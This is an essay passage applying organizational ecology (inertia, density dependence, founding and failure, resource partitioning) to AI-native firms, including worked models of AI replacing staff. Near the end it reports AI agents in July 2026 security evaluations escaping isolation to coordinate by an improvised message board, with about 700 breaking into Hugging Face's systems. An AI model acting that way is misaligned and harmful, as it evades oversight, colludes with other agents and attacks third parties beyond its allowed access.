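American air travel was an industry of roughly this kind. From 1938 until deregulation in October 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they charged. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985, leaving out 42 others for lack of data on their size. They examined four core changes in product and market strategy: widening the range of what an airline carried (passengers, mail, parcels, freight), narrowing that range, entering other businesses by acquisition, and selling off other businesses. For each kind of change, and for failure, they estimated how much the airline's age, size and past changes, and deregulation, multiplied its rate.

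The theory failed on two counts. Kelly and Amburgey expected deregulation to bring more core changes, but it brought fewer. If their coefficients are read as ordinary logarithmic ones, the rate at which airlines diversified fell by about 88 per cent, after allowing for earlier changes, and the rate at which they sold off other businesses fell by about 96 per cent. These percentages are rough because the paper describes the coefficients as standardized, and the second rests on only ten events. The rate at which airlines changed what they carried did not shift significantly. Core changes also had no significant effect on whether an airline failed.

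How much the first result counts against inertia is debatable. Kelly and Amburgey took the theory to predict that organizations change more when their environment does, but organizations that mostly carry on as before during an upheaval are inert by Hannan and Freeman's definition. However, the airlines did change after deregulation in ways the study did not record, adopting hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer programmes, complicated fares and two-tier pay agreements. Kelly and Amburgey suggest that airlines stopped diversifying because they wanted the money for their growing core business, which looks more like a strategic decision than an inability to act.

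The second result is weaker than it seems because it rests on only 62 failures. Selling other businesses was estimated to double an airline's risk of failure, but the margin of error runs from about 30 per cent less risk to six times as much. The study could easily have missed an increase in risk as large as the theory predicts. Size was the only factor with a significant effect on failure. By the same reading of the coefficients, an airline with twice the assets had about 11 per cent less risk.

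The clearest pattern, which the 1984 theory had not included, was that airlines tended to repeat the same types of change. Each past change of a given type multiplied the rate of further changes of that type by at least eight, while past changes of other types mostly lowered it. Kelly and Amburgey call this momentum and suggest that inertia includes continuing to change in an accustomed direction as well as not changing. In this sense, an airline that had already bought several businesses would be inert if it bought another. But some of the effect may reflect lasting differences between airlines, since a management that likes acquisitions will have made more in the past and will make more in the future.

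### Do core changes kill?

Other populations give more support to the idea that core changes are dangerous. Kelly and Amburgey report that among voluntary organizations in Toronto, changing the service area or sponsor was associated with a higher risk of failure, while changing goals or structure was not. A new chief executive, which they count as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower risk. Among savings and loan associations in California, three core changes raised the risk and five had no relation to it. Including the four core changes studied in airlines, 5 of 16 raised the risk of failure. This is far more than chance would produce, but most core changes did not raise the risk.

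Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett (1993), in *Resetting the Clock*, studied a much larger dataset of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. They found that a change immediately raised the risk of failure. The effect differed by type of change and over time. They concluded that change can be both adaptive and disruptive.

Separating the content of a change from the process of changing makes this conclusion easier to understand. Content is what is different afterwards, and it may suit the environment better or worse than what it replaced. Process is the disruption of getting there, which does some harm even when the new arrangement is an improvement. Suppose that firms that stay as they are have a 5 per cent chance of failing each year. Firms that reorganize have a 10 per cent chance in the first year, which falls by two points a year until it settles at 2 per cent. After five years, 73 per cent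 of the reorganized firms survive, compared with 77 per cent of the others. After ten years, the figures are 66 and 60 per cent. Reorganization would therefore look harmful in a five-year study of these firms but beneficial in a ten-year one.

None of these studies assigned changes at random, so their results could be biased in either direction. A newspaper may change its format because it is losing readers, and the change will then seem to cause a closure that was coming anyway. But if only the healthiest organizations have the resources to change, change will look safer than it is.

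### Do organizations stiffen with age?

Ecologists have tested the effect of age on more populations, with mixed results. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, added a study of biotechnology firms to those that Kelly and Amburgey and Singh and Lumsden describe:

| Population | What happened as organizations aged |
|---|---|
| 389 voluntary organizations, Toronto, 1970–82 | Core changes became rarer and peripheral ones more common |
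| 756 day care centres, Toronto, 1971–89 | Core changes became more common |
| A cohort of day care centres, in a separate study | Strategic changes peaked in adolescence, fell, peaked again later and fell |
| 136 US airlines, 1962–85 | Two of four core changes became rarer |
| US business periodicals | All the changes studied became rarer |
| US health maintenance organizations (prepaid health plans) | Older ones took longer to convert from nonprofit to for-profit |
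| Semiconductor companies | Strategy moved further from where it had started |
| Biotechnology firms | Patenting moved into new areas more slowly |

The Toronto result depends on the method. The longer an organization has gone without a change, the more likely one becomes. When the researchers controlled for the time since the last change, core changes became rarer as organizations aged. Without that control, every kind of change, including core changes, seemed to become more common with age, and Kelly and Amburgey still cite the study for that finding. Singh and Lumsden count the semiconductor result as evidence of growing flexibility, but it is a poor test because a company's strategy can drift further from its starting point every year even while the drift slows.

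Older organizations may be slower to change for several reasons. Selection can leave an older cohort with a larger proportion of inert organizations, even if no single organization has become more inert. Alternatively, each organization may become more rigid as it accumulates procedures, or as suppliers and customers come to depend on it staying the same. Le Mens and colleagues propose that staff resist changes to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. This resistance slows change, which gives staff still longer to get used to the existing arrangements. In their model, this happens even with constant staff turnover, as long as some people stay.

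They also define inertia as a fall in the maximum speed at which an organization could change. Its actual speed may be lower because its managers expect stable conditions and see no need to reorganize. Most tests, including theirs, can measure only the actual speed, so even a clear decline with age doesn't prove that older organizations would be unable to change if they had to.

### The case for managers

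Many management researchers object that this gives managers too small a role, and side with the strategic choice view that Astley and Van de Ven described. A later version is the theory of dynamic capabilities, which Teece and colleagues set out in 1997. It attributes a firm's success to its ability to build and rearrange its skills and resources as its markets change. On this account, some firms are good at changing, and competition can reward that ability.

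Singh and Lumsden replied to the charge that organizational ecology denies free will. Hannan and Freeman had accepted from the start that leaders devise strategies and help their organizations adapt. An organization's environment also consists largely of other organizations, so the pressure on one firm results partly from the decisions of managers elsewhere. Ecological models are also probabilistic, so a badly adapted organization has a small chance of surviving for a long time.

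Singh and Lumsden also conceded that ecologists had neglected change within organizations, and that improved models would have to include it along with founding and failure. Critics had also complained that ecologists studied trivial organizations instead of giant corporations. Singh and Lumsden replied that well over 100 companies had left the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies, in five years. But many of those companies left through mergers, acquisitions and buyouts, which don't necessarily indicate failure. Singh and Lumsden accepted that selection probably matters less for very large organizations.

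The airline evidence does not fully support either side. Kelly and Amburgey concluded that managers have more discretion than ecologists had typically proposed, but that an organization's history limits how they can use it. They advise managers who want a new direction to consider a series of small steps, which may work better than one large shift. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which adaptation is nearly hopeless, since enough small steps can change an organization a great deal. Small steps may also make it harder for humans to steer organizations, because a firm could hand over its decisions to AI a few at a time, without ever making a change large enough for its partners to debate.

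### How much inertia the evidence supports

These tests contradict the strong version of the premise, in which organizations almost never change their core and populations change through births and deaths. Kelly and Amburgey counted 89 core changes, of four kinds, among the 136 airlines, and 62 of the airlines failed. Adaptation was therefore at least as frequent as failure, even with hubs and frequent-flyer programmes left out. The evidence fits a weaker version reasonably well. Core changes are uncommon (fewer than one per airline), they probably become rarer with age in many populations, and some are dangerous. The productivity figures for American manufacturing, where most growth came from changes inside existing factories, are compatible with this version, because a factory can become much more productive without changing its goals or its forms of authority.

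The main weakness of this evidence for the argument about AI is that it covers technology and authority least, and these are the two core features that change when an organization hands decisions to an AI system. Kelly and Amburgey studied market strategy and noted that goals, authority and technology still needed the same kind of test. The Toronto studies add evidence on goals and sponsorship.

If authority is as hard to change as the theory supposes, organizations would be slow both to give up human control and to restore it. The accounting firm would be slow to drop its sign-off, which would protect human control for a while but leave the firm vulnerable to faster rivals. Once it had dismissed its reviewers and built its routines around the software, it would be just as slow to bring the sign-off back.

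## Founding and failure: how populations of organizations turn over

If established accounting firms are slow to drop human sign-off and slow to restore it later, the amount of human review in the trade depends heavily on which firms open and which close. Organizational ecologists have counted foundings and failures in many industries, sometimes over more than a century, and their findings give some idea of what to expect from AI-native firms.

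### Why young and small organizations fail

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave several reasons why new organizations fail more often than older ones, a pattern known as the liability of newness. As Singh and Lumsden summarize his argument, people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and work out how to coordinate them. They also have to win clients from competitors the clients already know.

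Small organizations also fail more often, a pattern called the liability of smallness. They have more trouble raising money, regulations burden them more, and they can't offer staff the same job security or promotion prospects as large employers. American tax law gave owners of small firms a reason to sell to larger ones, and a sale removes a firm from the population even if it was doing well.

Most new organizations are small, so it is hard to tell whether they fail because they are new or because they are small. In a study of New York credit unions, older ones failed less often than younger ones, but more often once the researchers controlled for size. Haveman and David (2008) report this result in *Ecologists and Institutionalists* and say the consensus at the time was that failure rates fall with size and rise with age. The first few years may be different, because a new firm can live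 for a while on the money it started with, and its risk of failure rises as that money runs out. A well-funded AI-native firm could therefore look safe for several years without a viable business.

AI could plausibly weaken some of these liabilities. Difficulty hiring matters less to a firm with six employees if it never needs a seventh, and people have fewer roles to learn if software can already prepare the monthly accounts. But AI does little to win over clients who would rather stay with an accountant they know.

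### What organizations keep from their founding

Stinchcombe also proposed that organizations take on features of the society in which they are founded and keep them long afterwards, which ecologists call imprinting. An accounting firm founded while banks insist on a signature will probably organize itself around the partners who sign, but a firm founded after banks have begun to accept software logs has no reason to do so. If both firms are inert, they will still differ in twenty years, even though they will then deal with the same banks.

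Organizations founded in crowded markets should also fail more often throughout their lives, even if the crowding later eases. An organization that starts among many competitors has few resources to spare for building good routines, and it may have to settle for poorer clients on the edge of the market and then commit itself to serving them. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes this lasting effect as possibly the most robust finding in the research programme on density.

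### Legitimacy first, then competition

Density is the number of organizations of a given form, and density dependence is the effect of density on founding and failure rates. When a form is new, few people take it for granted. Investors are wary, customers and suppliers need an explanation of what the firm does, and existing rules may not allow for it. Each additional firm makes the form more familiar, although the second adds much more legitimacy than the two-hundredth.

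Competition, by contrast, rises roughly with the square of density, because ten firms make 45 possible pairs of competitors and a hundred make 4,950. At low density, a new firm mostly helps the others by making the organizational form more familiar, while at high density it mostly takes their customers, staff and investors.

Ecologists commonly express this in two formulas, where *N* is density:

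founding rate is proportional to *N*^*a* × exp(*g* × *N*²), with *a* positive and *g* negative

failure rate is proportional to exp(*b* × *N* + *c* × *N*²), with *b* negative and *c* positive

The founding rate is the rate for the whole population, while the failure rate is the risk to each organization. The founding rate is highest when *N* is the square root of *a* / (−2*g*), and the failure rate is lowest when *N* is −*b* / (2*c*).

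Take an invented form with *a* = 0.5, *g* = −0.000025, *b* = −0.02 and *c* = 0.0001. Foundings peak at the square root of 0.5 / 0.00005, which is 100, and failure rates are lowest at 0.02 / 0.0002, which is also 100. To turn the proportions into numbers, suppose that one firm opens a year when only one exists, and that a firm's yearly risk of failure starts at 10 per cent when the form is brand new:

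| Firms in existence | Foundings a year | Each firm's yearly risk of failure | Failures a year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.8% | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 8.3% | 0.8 | +2.3 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 4.7% | 2.4 | +4.3 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.7% | 3.7 | +4.1 |
| 150 | 7.0 | 4.7% | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 10.0% | 20.0 | −14.8 |

The population grows slowly, then quickly, and levels off just short of 150 firms, a level ecologists call the carrying capacity. After that, about seven firms still open and seven close every year, so the kinds of firms in the industry can keep changing while the total stays the same.

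### Unions, newspapers, carmakers and breweries

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the founding formula on the 479 American national labour unions founded from 1836 to 1985. The number of unions stayed near zero until about the Civil War, grew rapidly from about 1881 to 1905, and peaked at 211 in 1954. They estimated *a* at 0.423 and *g* at −0.000021, which implies that the founding rate roughly doubled as the number of unions rose from 10 to 100, peaked at about 100 unions, then fell by a third as the number rose to 211. They found elsewhere that the rate at which unions disbanded first fell and then rose as the number of unions grew, as the theory predicts.

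Hannan and Freeman also tried measures of wages, business failures, patents and national income, and none of them removed the effect of density. But the number of unions had only one long rise, so the effect of anything else that changed over the same decades could be mistaken for the effect of density. They ran into this problem when they compared craft unions, which organize one occupation, with industrial unions, which organize everyone at a workplace. When there were 50 industrial unions, the founding rate of craft unions was 29 per cent of what it would have been with none, while the number of craft unions had no detectable effect on the founding of industrial ones. Once they allowed for differences between historical periods, the effect on craft unions disappeared, and the data were not enough to determine whether the number of industrial unions or the historical period explained the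 lower founding rate.

Foundings also came in waves. The founding rate was about 2.3 times as high after a year with 15 new unions as after a year with none, presumably because would-be founders took the earlier foundings as a sign of opportunity. An earlier study of newspapers in Argentina and Ireland found a similar pattern. Another newspaper study, which Singh and Lumsden review, found that political turmoil affected which papers opened and closed but not their circulation, which depended more on customers and competitors. This suggests that a paper's survival did not depend only on how well it sold.

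The number of firms in an industry can fall sharply after its peak, as it did in the American car industry. Carroll and Hannan identified 2,149 car producers between 1885 and 1981, and more than 3,000 other organized attempts that never reached production. According to Carroll, the number of producers peaked at almost 350 around 1910 and had fallen below 50 by 1945. Many other industries have had a similar shakeout, but in the basic model the number of firms levels off, as in the invented example. Crowding at founding can cause a decline, because the firms that opened at the peak continue to fail at a high rate, but Carroll notes that the measured effect is rarely strong enough to explain falls this large.

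The number of organizations in a population can also recover. The United States had 43 brewers in 1983 and more than 400 in 1995. Most of the newcomers were microbreweries, which make beer in small batches, or brewpubs, which sell it where they brew it. Carroll and Swaminathan found that each of these forms had to establish its own legitimacy, even though breweries were already familiar.

### Does density measure legitimacy?

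The theory infers legitimacy from density, the number of organizations, and never measures it directly. Zucker in 1989 and Baum and Powell in 1995 objected that density is a weak proxy that may hide other causes. They belong to the institutionalist school, which studies how norms, laws and shared beliefs shape organizations. Haveman and David explain that, for institutionalists, legitimacy can also come from laws or expert approval, neither of which has to follow the number of firms.

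Carroll replies that nobody can now find out what people took for granted decades or centuries ago, so it is sensible to infer it from a formal model until a better measure exists. He agrees that legal standing has powerful effects, citing Prohibition as an example, but thinks researchers should account for it separately from familiarity.

This defends the use of density but does not show that legitimacy causes the early rise. Hannan and Freeman themselves gave a different reason to expect that rise. Existing unions were often the only place where people could learn how to run a union, so more unions meant more potential founders. A count of unions can't separate these explanations. If a shortage of experienced founders holds back AI-native firms, AI systems that can teach people how to set up and run a firm might shorten the slow early phase considerably. They would help much less if the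 obstacle is clients' unfamiliarity with this kind of firm.

The early rise also varies more than the formula implies. Singh and Lumsden describe studies of early telephone companies in which greater density brought competition, with no sign of an earlier benefit. *Organizational form emergence*, a meta-analysis by Bogaert, Boone and colleagues (2016), found that density promotes legitimacy on average, but that the effect varies widely between populations and tends to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries. These findings give no clear prediction for an AI-native accounting firm, which works for profit but manufactures nothing.

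Lander and Heugens (2017) found in another meta-analysis, *Better Together*, that density's effects also differ between historical periods and can be larger once a form has become a clear category. Political and social approval strengthened density's effect on foundings and reduced failures. The institutionalists were therefore right that density alone leaves out a good deal, and combining the two approaches explains turnover better than the ecological model alone.

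A growing number of organizations does not always make their form legitimate. Haveman and David report that it did not for makers of disk arrays, a type of data storage, because most producers had come from other industries and still identified mainly with those. Dutch accounting had a related problem between 1884 and 1939, when several professional associations fought over what an accounting firm should be. Bogaert, Boone and Carroll (2010), in *Organizational form emergence and competing professional schemata of Dutch accounting, 1884–1939*, found that this conflict blurred the form and made it harder to legitimate.

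### Generalists and specialists

Density counts every firm equally, but large and small firms often serve different customers. Carroll's resource partitioning theory (1985) applies to markets where large firms have lower costs and most customers want similar things, but scattered groups want something else. A generalist sells to a broad range of customers, and a specialist sells to one of the scattered groups.

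When a market has many generalists, some can't hold a place in the centre, so they move outwards and use their size to take customers from specialists. As the largest generalists drive out the others, the survivors concentrate on the centre and leave more of the edges to specialists. Specialists then fail at a lower rate, and more of them open. Hannan's encyclopedia entry *Organizations, Demography of* adds that large generalists can rarely take over all the customers of the firms they displace, because people have fixed ideas about what kind of organization a large generalist is. Mass-production brewers, for example, had difficulty copying microbreweries because drinkers did not see the mass producers as authentic.

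The model that *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches* (Dobrev, Kim and Carroll, 2003) applies to American carmakers likewise predicts that the smallest producers benefit when a few large firms hold most of the market. Even successful specialists may hold very little of the market. In late 1989, 175 of the 200 American breweries that Carroll and Swaminathan identified were microbreweries or brewpubs, but these had a minimal combined market share.

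### What to expect of AI-native organizations

If AI-native accounting firms are a distinct form, and if density works for them as it did for unions, few will open at first, because clients, banks and insurers will have to learn what such a firm is and whether to trust its accounts. Foundings will then surge, partly because each wave encourages the next, until competition slows them. A shakeout may well follow, though this prediction is based more on what happened in other industries than on the model. Firms that open at the height of the surge should be the most likely to fail.

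The formulas relate foundings to the number of firms rather than to time, so they can't predict how long each phase will last. Unions took about 45 years to begin their explosive growth, while carmakers reached their peak about 25 years after the first ones appeared. The slow phase may be shorter in countries that start later. European carmakers gained legitimacy from the spread of car manufacturing abroad but competed mainly with firms at home, and an accountant in Lisbon might benefit in the same way from AI-native firms in London.

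This pattern may not appear if AI-native firms don't become a form of their own. An AI-native law firm may present itself to clients as a law firm and to investors as a software company. If most of these firms take their identity from an older industry, as the makers of disk arrays did, having more of them may do little to make the form familiar. Or they may need little new legitimacy because clients already accept law firms, and competition would then dominate from the start.

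If many AI-native firms failed, work would not necessarily return to people. The number of American unions levelled off about 40 years before their membership began to grow rapidly. The number of AI-native firms could likewise fall while the survivors take over most of an industry, so their market share is a better guide to human control than the number of firms.

Resource partitioning offers some hope for human-run firms. If a few AI-heavy generalists came to handle most ordinary monthly accounts, human-run specialists could serve clients with unusual needs, such as a family business in the middle of an inheritance dispute. This would work only if the generalists couldn't serve those clients cheaply, but AI may make it much easier to tailor a service to each client. The safest niche is probably clients who want a person to do the work, since a generalist would have to give up part of its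 cost advantage to provide one. But if these specialists end up with as small a share as the microbreweries had in 1989, people will control very little of the market even if they still run many firms.

The analogy with earlier industries is weakest when it comes to defining an organization. Hannan notes that organizations can have several layers, from single sites to business groups such as the Korean *chaebol*, and that most research counts only autonomous organizations. One company could run a hundred AI bookkeeping services, each with its own name, prices and clients, and researchers would still count one firm. In the invented example, suppose one of the 100 firms on record runs 100 additional services. If each service affects the others as a separate firm would, the real density is 200 and each firm's yearly risk of failure is 10 per cent, not the 3.7 per cent that the recorded density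 implies. The company could also open and close services every week without adding any foundings or failures to the records.

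## Whether AI makes organizations easier to change or easier to replace

Established firms and newcomers can both buy software that lets a company open a bookkeeping service in a week. An established firm can use it to reorganize, while a newcomer can use it to take that firm's clients. AI could therefore speed up both adaptation and selection, and the important question is which it speeds up more.

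### How AI could make change easier

An accounting firm can use AI without developing it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models the cost of an AI system as a training cost that all its users share, plus a running cost for each use. If training a system costs $10 million, each user's share is $100,000 with 100 users and $1,000 with 10,000. AI can therefore become cheaper as more firms adopt it, even if it doesn't improve, and an old firm can buy it as easily as a new one.

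In Banerjee and Singh's model, an organization replaces an employee with AI once the AI costs less, after allowing for risks such as unreliable work, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation. Because of this threshold, a small fall in cost can abruptly change much of the workforce, even if no competitor has taken any business. But they calculate what would minimize an organization's costs, which may differ from what it does. The model leaves out behaviour and politics, which cause much of the inertia in organizations, for example when the head of a review department argues for keeping the reviewers.

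AI could also make reorganizing faster. In the theory of cascades, the three-unit organization in which one unit answers to two others spent an average of 2.3 months reorganizing when each unit took four months to adjust. If AI rewrote the procedures and converted the records so that each unit adjusted in one month, the average would fall to about 0.6 months. The saving would be smaller if the units all relied on the same AI system, because a change in one would then be more likely to force changes in the others. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.9 doubles intricacy (the average number of further changes) from 0.58 to 1.17, so reorganizing would take about 1.2 months on average, even with one-month adjustments.

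Selection favours inertia less when managers can foresee the effects of a change, and AI might also help with this. Software that had read all the accounting firm's contracts could warn the partners, before they dropped the sign-off, that their insurance covers only signed accounts. Firms would then start fewer changes that harm them, so willingness to change would be less of a handicap.

### How AI could make replacement easier

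A firm that keeps its old structure may be unable to get the largest gains from AI. In the opening example, the rival used the same software but was faster and cheaper because it had changed who has the final say, which is a core feature of an organization.

*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) makes a similar argument about research teams that use large language models. Members of an established team already know who is responsible for what, and changing this means renegotiating it, so the existing division of labour limits how much a new technology alters the team's structure. New teams have much less to renegotiate, so the paper hypothesizes that reorganization will be most visible among them. If the same is true of firms, almost every firm in an industry could adopt AI while only the newest reorganized around it.

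Organizations that buy AI late may also gain less from it than those that buy it early. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes research by Pontikes and Barnett on organizations that moved quickly into a field of knowledge once others had shown its value. These organizations gained less from it in the market than those with a long commitment to the field. An accounting firm that waits for AI-native rivals to succeed before buying similar software could have the same disadvantage.

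Starting a rival firm also becomes cheaper. A new firm can rent software instead of hiring and training people, and if a successful firm consists mostly of software, a founder may be able to copy much of it.

AI could also make foresight worse. If nobody can explain why a system approved a set of accounts, it is hard to tell which of the firm's other practices depend on how the system approves them. *Evolutionary Logics* cites a model by Levinthal in which organizations become much less able to find and reach better arrangements as their parts become more interdependent, because one badly fitting part can harm the others in more ways.

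A firm that adapts well to AI may find the next change harder. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) simulates a firm in which AI slows the supply of new senior staff to 36 per cent of its 2022 rate. The firm runs short of seniors in 2032, and by 2050 it loses 9 per cent of its work to the shortage. A firm that captures more of its own expertise in AI loses only 2 per cent. But its "frontier capacity", roughly its ability to deal with work that AI does not yet cover, falls to 22 per cent of the 2022 level, compared with 47 per cent in the first firm.

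In the simulation, a quarter of the work becomes uncodified again in 2040, as might happen after new regulation or a new product. A firm with AI, juniors and few seniors is fully productive until then, but has too few experts to codify the changed work. The simulation shows how such a trap could arise, not how common it is.

### A faster firm can have more inertia

An organization's inertia depends on how quickly it changes relative to its environment, so it can speed up and still become more inert. Suppose an accounting firm needs 18 months to reorganize and market conditions last 24 months. The ratio of reorganization time to the duration of conditions is 18 / 24 = 0.75, and the firm's structure suits its market for six months in each cycle. AI then cuts the reorganization to 6 months, but conditions now last only 4. The ratio rises to 6 / 4 = 1.5, and each reorganization ends two months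 after the conditions it was meant for have gone. By this measure the firm is twice as inert, even though it reorganizes three times as fast. If conditions had lasted 8 months, the ratio would still be 0.75.

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, provides one measure of how quickly they are improving. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software, and finds the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows 32-fold during an 18-month reorganization and roughly triples during a 6-month one. A firm that designs its new structure around what AI can do at the start of a reorganization will finish with much more capable AI than the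 structure was designed for.

METR's estimate of the doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, including their failed attempts, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The task lengths were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

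It is less clear what the measure means for a firm. In January, METR (2026) published a note by one of the measure's main authors on how people misread it. A model with a 10-hour task length can't necessarily take over all 10-hour tasks, since some are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the length does not double the work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, the lengths were 40 to 100 times shorter. The tasks are also self-contained, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to work a new employee or freelancer could do without an experienced colleague's knowledge.

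Reorganizing a firm takes a lot of judgment, and models do worse on work that requires it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one of METR's newer tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of task length with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had implied.

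METR's measure is therefore good evidence that the technology is changing quickly, but it isn't a basis for the 4 months in the example, because an accounting firm's environment also includes banks, insurers, courts and clients. A new model doesn't immediately change what they will accept. If banks take three years to decide whether to lend on unsigned accounts, the firm has three years to prepare for that decision, however often the software improves.

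### Coders, writers and copies of an AI

The model in which Imas and colleagues have people and AI agents sort into competing firms helps to show when a firm could change in small steps and when it would have to change all at once. Their worked example begins with six coders and six writers. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. A firm's competence depends on the average scores of its staff:

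competence = 2 / (1 / average coding + 1 / average writing)

This is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the weaker of the two skills. A firm of coders has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill and has a competence of 5. Output per worker is then

competence × exp(1.75 × *m* / (1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

where *m* is the number of workers and *c* is their average coordination. The exponential is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the net cost of working with more colleagues, which keeps rising with size as long as *c* is below 1. At the best size of six, coders alone produce 5.0 units each, but three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each, although none of them has become more skilled.

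The example then adds two coordinators, who score only 1 on each skill but have a *c* of 0.97. When one joins each team, total output rises from 165 to 182. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone but earns 2.41 in a team.

In the model, firms can make unlimited copies of an AI agent at a cost of 1 unit each, in the same units as wages. Suppose each copy matches the average person working alone, with a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78. All fourteen people keep their jobs, because teams of people with different skills still outperform teams of identical copies, but their wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 for coders and writers and from 2.41 to 1.30 for coordinators. Comparing AI with individual people would therefore be a poor way to predict which firms survive.

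Raising the AI's skills above 9 makes each copy more productive but leaves the best size of an all-AI firm at about seven copies. Only better coordination (*c*) increases the best size, which has no limit once *c* is above 1. When a firm that is already large grows tenfold, its output per copy is multiplied by about 10^(*c* − 1), which is a loss of about 9 per cent if *c* is 0.96 and a gain of about 10 per cent if *c* is 1.04.

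Imas and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a very large market, if AI coordination is below the threshold, each firm's market share shrinks towards zero. Above the threshold, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market itself. They add that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent such concentration in practice.

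### Gradual and sudden displacement

People can lose their jobs in two ways in this model. Imas and colleagues illustrate both with AI copies that cost 1 and people who could earn 1 elsewhere.

In the gradual case, AI coordination stays at 0.96, just below that of a human coordinator, while the AI's skills at coding and writing improve from 3 to 3.4. A firm that employs both people and AI reduces its coders and writers steadily from 4.58 to zero, which it reaches when the AI's skills are at about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

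In the sudden case, the AI's skills stay at 4 while its coordination improves. The formula for output per worker gives the best all-AI firm 13.4 units per copy when coordination is 0.84 and 14.1 when it is 0.86. The best all-human firm produces 13.8 per person in both cases. AI therefore becomes the cheaper option somewhere between 0.84 and 0.86, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero. Imas and colleagues warn that an improvement this decisive could be too small for any benchmark to detect.

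Whether AI makes firms easier to change or easier to replace depends on how productive firms are when they employ both people and AI. If such a mixed firm produces more per worker than the weighted average of an all-human and an all-AI firm, which tends to happen when the skills of people and AI complement each other, they work together and employment changes gradually. If it produces less than that average, people and AI work in separate firms, and one kind of firm can suddenly displace the other. This can happen when AI is both more productive than people and better at coordinating. An economy can move from the first situation to the second as AI coordination improves, with unemployment rising slowly and then jumping.

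These results depend on several assumptions. The supply of people is fixed, while AI copies are unlimited at a constant price. A single average describes how well a firm's staff work together, whether they are people, copies or both. Buyers care about price and not about who did the work. Firms earn no profit, and a more efficient set of firms always replaces a less efficient one.

Founding, closing and reorganizing a firm also take no time and cost nothing in the model, so it has no inertia and can't show whether all-human firms close or replace their staff with copies. Inertia theory suggests that gradual displacement would happen mostly by adaptation, because even quite inert firms can manage a series of small changes. Sudden displacement would happen mostly by selection, because a firm would have to replace its staff, technology and forms of authority all at once to survive, and ecologists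 consider that sort of change the most dangerous.

Current AI systems seem well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ord that an AI team's output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. With those values as *c* in the example, the best AI team would have between two and five copies. The estimate leaves out the time that larger teams save, so it probably understates their value.

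AI agents have also coordinated on a large scale when nobody wanted them to. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another improvised a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did this instead of their assigned tasks, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they would run a firm, but it suggests that human limits on coordination are a poor guide to how well AI agents will coordinate.

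### Adopt or be undercut

*Adopt or Be Undercut* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) makes a more direct argument for selection. It distinguishes three types of firm: non-adopters, which don't use AI; augmenters, which add AI to an organization of people; and AI-native firms. In the opening example, the accounting firm that kept its sign-off was an augmenter and its rival was AI-native.

Company directors have a duty to deliver economic efficiency, which gives them a reason to adopt AI. Once some firms adopt it, the rest must compete with the adopters' lower costs. Firms that don't adopt AI then leave the market, augmenters end up in a trap, and the AI-native firm becomes the equilibrium if certain conditions hold.

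The directors' duty affects an organization through the directors' decisions, so its effects count as adaptation, even if the directors feel they have no choice. The cost benchmark can lead to either adaptation or replacement. KPMG's auditor cut its fee and kept KPMG as a client, but a firm that can't match the lower price may close.

The model of Imas and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that augmenters are always in a trap. In the model, mixed firms have the lowest costs and all-AI firms lose as long as the skills of people and AI complement each other. Augmenters are at a disadvantage only once mixing people and AI costs more than using AI alone. The risk-adjusted costs of Banerjee and Singh are another reason for doubt, since an accounting firm might save money by keeping its reviewers if mistakes were expensive enough. *Adopt or Be Undercut* refers in its subtitle to the "structural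 inevitability" of business AI, but its conclusion about AI-native firms is conditional. It illustrates its argument with examples from different sectors, and one of these, AI in British courts, is a weak example of competitive selection because a court can't easily lose its cases to a cheaper rival.

### When selection would overtake adaptation

Selection takes time too. A new firm has to open, win clients and grow before it can displace anyone, and the conditions that favour it have to last that long. With invented numbers:

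| Conditions last | An established firm reorganizes in | A new firm opens and wins clients in | Which firms keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 30 months | Established firms |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | Both |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | New firms |
| 4 months | 6 months | 9 months | Neither |

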